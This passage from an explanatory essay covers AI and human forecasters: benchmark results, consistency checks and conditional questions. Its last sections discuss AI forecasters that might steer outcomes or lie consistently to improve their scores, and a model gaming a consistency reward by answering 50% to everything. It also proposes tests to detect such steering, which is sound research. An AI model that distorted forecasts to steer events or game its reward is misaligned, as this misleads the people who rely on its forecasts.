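The lottery makes honesty the better choice, but it barely favours the more accurate forecaster. When there are several independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The more accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but it can rise very slowly. If every event has a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who always reports 80% needs about 16,000 events to have a 90% chance of beating a rival who always reports 90%. With the same reports, about 100 events would be enough if the prize went to the best total Brier score. According to *WOMAC* (2025), all the earlier remedies that made honesty the better choice gave up a deterministic rule for choosing the winner.

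It is unclear how much harm the prizes did in practice. Tetlock and colleagues cite a study that found very little overconfidence among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, about the same as among weather forecasters, though the results of the rounding study were less favorable for their most extreme forecasts. Exaggeration is also riskier over hundreds of questions than over one, and many participants seem to have cared more about the puzzle than the reward.

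Developers of AI forecasters run the same kind of contest whenever they test many models and keep only the best. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a model that forecasts 100% has a four-in-five chance of outscoring one that forecasts the correct 80%. Testing models on many unrelated questions reduces this problem, but testing them on many questions that all depend on the same election does not, because the group of questions still rewards whichever model made the boldest correct guess about the election.

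### Forecasters without influence

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that most predictions have little or no effect on what they predict. A volunteer who gives oil a 30% chance of passing $115 a barrel, for example, does not move its price. Tournaments can therefore show how wording, categories and prizes distort answers, but not whether any format stops a forecaster from steering events. Accurate yes-or-no forecasts from people who could not steer events are not evidence that the binary guarantee works.

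The post names exceptions, including forecasts of pandemics, floods and the dangers of new technologies, which can lead governments to act. It also suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from forecasters silently assuming different responses, such as strict regulation or none. Even if two forecasters agree about the technology, the one who expects a warning to work will give a lower number than the one who expects people to ignore it. The question superforecasters found most informative in the conditional-trees study leaves less room for this confusion, because it specifies both a disaster and the failure of the world's response to it.

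## How AI forecasters respond to question format

AI forecasters now enter the same tournaments as people, and the best of them do about as well as the best humans on short questions with a deadline. Tests of other formats are fewer and mostly older, and they show considerable inconsistency. Researchers have hardly tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI forecasters, steer the events they predict.

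### How accurate they are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast future events. On its index, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that as of October 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. Going by Harford's description, the index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier penalty. The superforecasters' score then corresponds to a penalty of about 0.097, and the best AI system's penalty is less than 0.001 higher.

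AI systems caught up with superforecasters in about two years. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reported that experts clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that leading models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The best AI penalty was still 0.017 above the superforecasters' when the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend to parity in around November 2026. In July 2026, a little earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from Cassi AI at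 the top.

The human forecasts are the weak point of the comparison. Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters answered in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself concedes that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

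Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, where a score of zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in the spring of 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to count as a win for either side (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so including the weaker bots made the team much worse.

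Tests on events that have already happened are less convincing. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review, discusses a system that scored slightly better than superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions (0.108 against 0.111, where lower is better). Its developers acknowledged that some of its search results might have given away the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that their live test, on 64 markets, was too small to show whether the system was more or less accurate than the market consensus.

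Some of the accuracy on ForecastBench may also come from market prices. Many of its questions are taken from prediction markets, and the forecaster receives the current price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared AI and human forecasters with someone who just repeats that price. As of August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site had done worse than the price, and none had done reliably better after Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Forecasters may not be as accurate on questions that have no market, which include most questions about a particular policy.

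Averages also hide subjects that forecasters predict badly. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

### Contradictions as a sure loss

An asker can score a forecast's accuracy only after the event, but can check for contradictions between forecasts immediately. Suppose an AI forecaster answers 50% to "Will the merger go through?" and, in a separate session, 60% to "Will the merger fall through?" If it had to trade at those prices, someone could sell it a contract on each outcome, each paying $1 if that outcome happens, and receive $1.10 in total. Exactly one contract pays out, so the seller keeps 10 cents either way.

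Contradictions between plain and conditional answers are harder to see, but they lead to the same kind of loss. Suppose the forecaster puts a recession at 10%, a certain bank's failure at 50% if there is a recession, and both events at 10%. The first two answers imply 5% for the third. A trader can exploit the mismatch by buying one contract on the bank's failure that is refunded if there is no recession, buying half a recession contract, and selling one contract that pays if both events happen.

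| What happens | Conditional contract, bought at 50 cents | Half a recession contract, bought for 5 cents | "Both" contract, sold at 10 cents | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 0 | −5 | +10 | +5 cents |
| Recession, bank survives | −50 | +45 | +10 | +5 cents |
| Recession, bank fails | +50 | +45 | −90 | +5 cents |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a measure. They imagine that the forecaster's answers are the opening prices in a market run by Hanson's logarithmic rule, where prices move as people trade. The size of a contradiction is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If the answers to a question and its negation are a and b, this profit is

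−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For the merger, it is about 0.01. The trader moves the prices from 50% and 60% to about 45% and 55% and earns the same amount in either case. The profit is less than 10 cents because each trade makes the next one less favourable.

A contradiction of the same size in percentage points counts for more near the ends of the scale. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the guaranteed profit is more than five times as large. This makes sense for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

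### How often models contradict themselves

Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write groups of related questions, then asked the forecaster each question separately. They counted a group as a failure if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, roughly the size of the merger contradiction. The table shows some results for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| What the answers should satisfy | Failures, questions from forecasting platforms | Failures, questions from news articles |
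|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of two events together lies within the Fréchet limits | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| The plain answer is the weighted average of the two conditional ones | 47% | 45% |

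The model fails if it gives two wordings of the same question 50% and 60%, or 1% and 4%. In the first two rows, it failed about as often when a question was only reworded as when it was turned into its opposite, so trouble with the word "not" can't be the main cause. Its answers varied a lot from one session to the next, which someone who asked each question only once would never have noticed.

Many wrong answers pass the checks in the middle two rows, which makes the low rates there less impressive. If two events each have a probability of 50%, the Fréchet limits allow any probability from 0 to 50% that both happen. The conditional check allows only one value, and the model often missed it.

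These rates are two years old, and there are a few hints that current forecasters do much better. Alexander's July 2026 essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, compares two AI forecasters on the same questions. FutureSearch's forecaster gave a 7% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. On a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, they gave 1% and 2.2%. Both pairs would easily pass the rewording test, even though the forecasts come from rival companies. But these are only two questions, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that AI forecasters still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly. He works with Preseen, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

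Consistency is useful partly because it correlates with accuracy. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the size of the contradictions in the conditional check correlated with the Brier penalty at 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. The negation check is a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link arises because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, but errors on a general knowledge test correlated with the same penalties at only 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues also built 3,000 checks from questions that settle by 2028, so that developers can compare long-range forecasters without waiting for the outcomes.

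### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared its bot team with its professionals on each type of question. The scores use the same scale as before, where zero means a tie.

| Question type | Number of questions in spring 2026 | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
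| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Metaculus warns against giving these differences much weight, and a rough calculation supports this. If scores varied as much within each question type as they did overall, the uncertainty would be about 14 points either way for multiple choice and 8 for numeric questions, and all three spring results would be compatible with a tie. Bots also did worst on multiple choice in the first quarter of 2025, so the weakness may be real, but it has shrunk a lot.

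A more basic problem with using these scores to choose a format is that the questions of each type are about different events. A numeric question about car deliveries and a yes-or-no question about a stock market listing differ in much more than format. To isolate the effect of format, a tester would have to ask about the same event in several formats. "How many cars will Tesla deliver this quarter?" could become "Will Tesla deliver more than 350,000 cars this quarter?" or a choice between four ranges. A full numeric forecast already implies answers to the other two questions, so the tester could check for contradictions immediately and compare accuracy once the result is known.

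If the lead on numeric questions holds up, askers will have to choose between that lead and Oesterheld and colleagues' guarantee against large errors from steering. The guarantee holds only for questions with two possible outcomes, and numeric questions have many. The asker could use a numeric question when the forecast has no influence on the event, and a yes-or-no question when it does.

The source of the questions also affects how AI forecasters compare with humans. ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes the rest from prediction markets. AI systems matched superforecasters on the automatic questions in May 2026 and on the market questions in July. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the automatic questions suit AI systems because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and working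 out how often things happen, while market questions more often require judgment about a single unusual event.

### Conditional questions

Conditional questions matter most for safety, because they can fix the action that a forecast might otherwise change, but AI forecasters have looked weakest on them. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around the end of 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp what a condition means. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. They would not guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person. The institute was working on a better measurement.

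Using conditional questions to keep a forecast from changing the event may therefore produce a less accurate answer. That seems worth accepting when the forecast would strongly influence the event. In the epidemic example, no plain forecast was accurate, so even a mediocre conditional answer would be an improvement. A forecast that few people read would have little influence, so a plain question would be better.

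Even a correct conditional answer may not measure the effect of an action, as the factory example showed. A market can't pay out on an effect that no one can observe, but people can at least ask an AI system about it. FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts to its product after Alexander sent the company a draft of *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

An asker can get a causal forecast by splitting the question by whatever might affect both the action and the result. For the factory, the asker would request four answers: the chance of a profit with and without the factory, in a year of strong orders and in a year of weak ones. Since strong and weak years are equally common, the accurate answers average 50% with the factory and 55% without it, which correctly counts against building. The AI system only has to know that orders matter, not whether this year's are strong or weak.

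Ten background facts of this kind, each true or false, make 1,024 combinations. Nobody would ask a person for so many forecasts, but Alexander points out that with an AI system they only cost more money. At least one company already tries something similar, though he knows of no study of how well it works. The answers would be hard to check, since only one combination of facts occurs, and the asker then sees the result of only one action. A missing fact would also cause the same problem here as a missing arrow in a Bayesian network.

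### Splitting a question into parts

Many of the best systems break questions into sub-questions without being asked to. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, then collects recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model combines them. The system's high ranking is weak evidence that the sub-questions help, because the other stages contribute too.

FutureSearch explained its 7% forecast about respiratory infections as a chain of requirements that all had to be met, including a solution to the biology of more than 200 viruses, quick drug approvals and wide public use. Chains like this can push human estimates much too low. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, so there is no sign of a large error here, but both forecasts could be wrong, and the event is fourteen years away.

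Paleka and colleagues tested this more directly with a program that takes a question, generates related ones, gets a model's answers to all of them and replaces these with the consistent answers that a profit-seeking trader would move to. For the merger, it would turn 50% and 60% into about 45% and 55%. They tried it on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with negations, rewordings and pairs of conditional questions.

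The program made the model more consistent on whichever check it used, most on negations and least on conditional pairs. It did not reliably improve consistency on the other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. Some inconsistency remained even on the chosen check. For example, if three successive rewordings get 50%, 60% and 70%, correcting each of the first two against the next one gives about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. The test used only one weak model, and a system that looks up new information for each part might do better.

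A prompt's instructions can also divide a question into separate possibilities. Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own bots, which requires them to describe the status quo, one way the answer could be "no" and one way it could be "yes" before they give a probability. Spelling out the ways an outcome could happen raises people's estimates of its probability, so it makes sense to do this for both outcomes. The tournament does not show whether this helps, though, because Metaculus gives its bots nearly the same prompt in order to compare the models.

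### Training on settled questions

Developers can train a forecaster by reinforcement learning, rewarding its answers to yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are already known. Under a proper scoring rule, a model that contradicts itself always earns less reward than it could with consistent answers, so training discourages contradictions without a separate check. In the merger example, moving from 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% lowers the total logarithmic penalty by about 0.01 whether or not the merger goes through.

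That holds only for questions that resolve. If the condition in a conditional question never comes true, the answer is not scored, however inconsistent it is with the model's other answers. A model could therefore become very good at plain yes-or-no questions and remain unreliable on conditional ones. This may partly explain the institute's poor results on conditional questions, although nobody has shown that it does.

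Rewarding consistency directly would also cover the unsettled questions, but a model could exploit the reward. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several consistency checks, and by their formulas it passes seven of the ten. The three it fails include the two conditional checks whose results tracked accuracy most closely, so a developer training for consistency would do well to give those two the most weight.

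Several companies use models they trained themselves. In July 2026, the top three entries on ForecastBench's early leaderboard came from Torchcast, which combines its own models with commercial ones. The ranking covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the training contributed.

### Whether they steer

None of these results is evidence of steering. A model that gives 50% and 60% to opposite outcomes has made a mistake that doesn't benefit it, and the same is true of a model that makes poor conditional forecasts in a test where nobody was going to act on them. The errors would be evidence of steering if they tended to be in the direction that improves the model's score, and more so when the forecast has influence than when it has none.

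Tournaments can't show whether AI systems or people would use their forecasts to steer outcomes. The Metaculus prompt gives the bot a question, background, the settlement rules and a summary of the news. It doesn't mention readers who might act on the forecast. Hudson's small networks learned to steer outcomes, but they were not language models, and their training deliberately rewarded steering.

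Consistency checks would also miss a predictor that lies consistently. In the epidemic example, the lying predictor forecast a 90% risk with distancing and an 80% risk without it. If asked, it could also put the chance of distancing at 0% and the overall risk at 80%, and all four answers would be consistent.

A version of the test suggested in *Conditioning Predictive Models* could distinguish steering from overconfidence. Suppose the tester describes an event whose accurate forecast is 80%, and varies only how readers will respond to the forecast. A model that maximises its Brier score should go above 80% when readers follow the forecast and below 80% when they react against it. An overconfident model that adds five points should forecast 85% however readers respond.

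| What the tester says about readers | Accurate answer | Best-scoring answer | Overconfident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will not see the forecast | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Each extra point in the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Each extra point in the forecast lowers the chance by 0.2 points | 80% | 76% | 85% |

A model might pass just by treating the question as an algebra exercise, so the tester should also describe the readers in ordinary words instead of a formula and look for the same pattern.

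AI forecasts have begun to affect prices in real markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats one founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already made most of the easy profits. Buying underpriced contracts raises their price, so the system must have moved many prices towards its own estimates. Markets are supposed to work this way, and the price changes do not mean that the system changed any of the events it was forecasting.

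Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz's worry that the surest way to predict where a person will be is to put them there. The worry is reasonable, but it is about what the owners of such systems might do, not a report of what they have done. Alexander's question about the AI treaty comes closer to a real case. People in his movement were putting a lot of money and effort into the treaty, and forecasts of 1% and 2.2% could have helped to defeat it if those people had stopped because of them. He admits he was briefly alarmed, but he decided the question was too unusual for the systems to answer well and did not give up. Little can be inferred from one reader's reaction about how others would respond, and there is no reason to think either system was trying to discourage him.

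A project with a different purpose may offer the most promising test. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*, to study conditional and causal forecasts. A tester can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, repeating this many times to find the true probabilities. Replaying also shows what would have happened if the player had chosen differently, which can't be observed in real decisions. If a player followed an AI system's advice, the tester could replay the rejected moves to see whether the system's warnings about them were false. The tester could also check whether false warnings were more common when the rejected move had the less predictable outcome, and whether they disappeared when the player ignored the advice. A model may behave differently in a game than when it advises a government,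 so finding no problem in Freeciv would be only partly reassuring.
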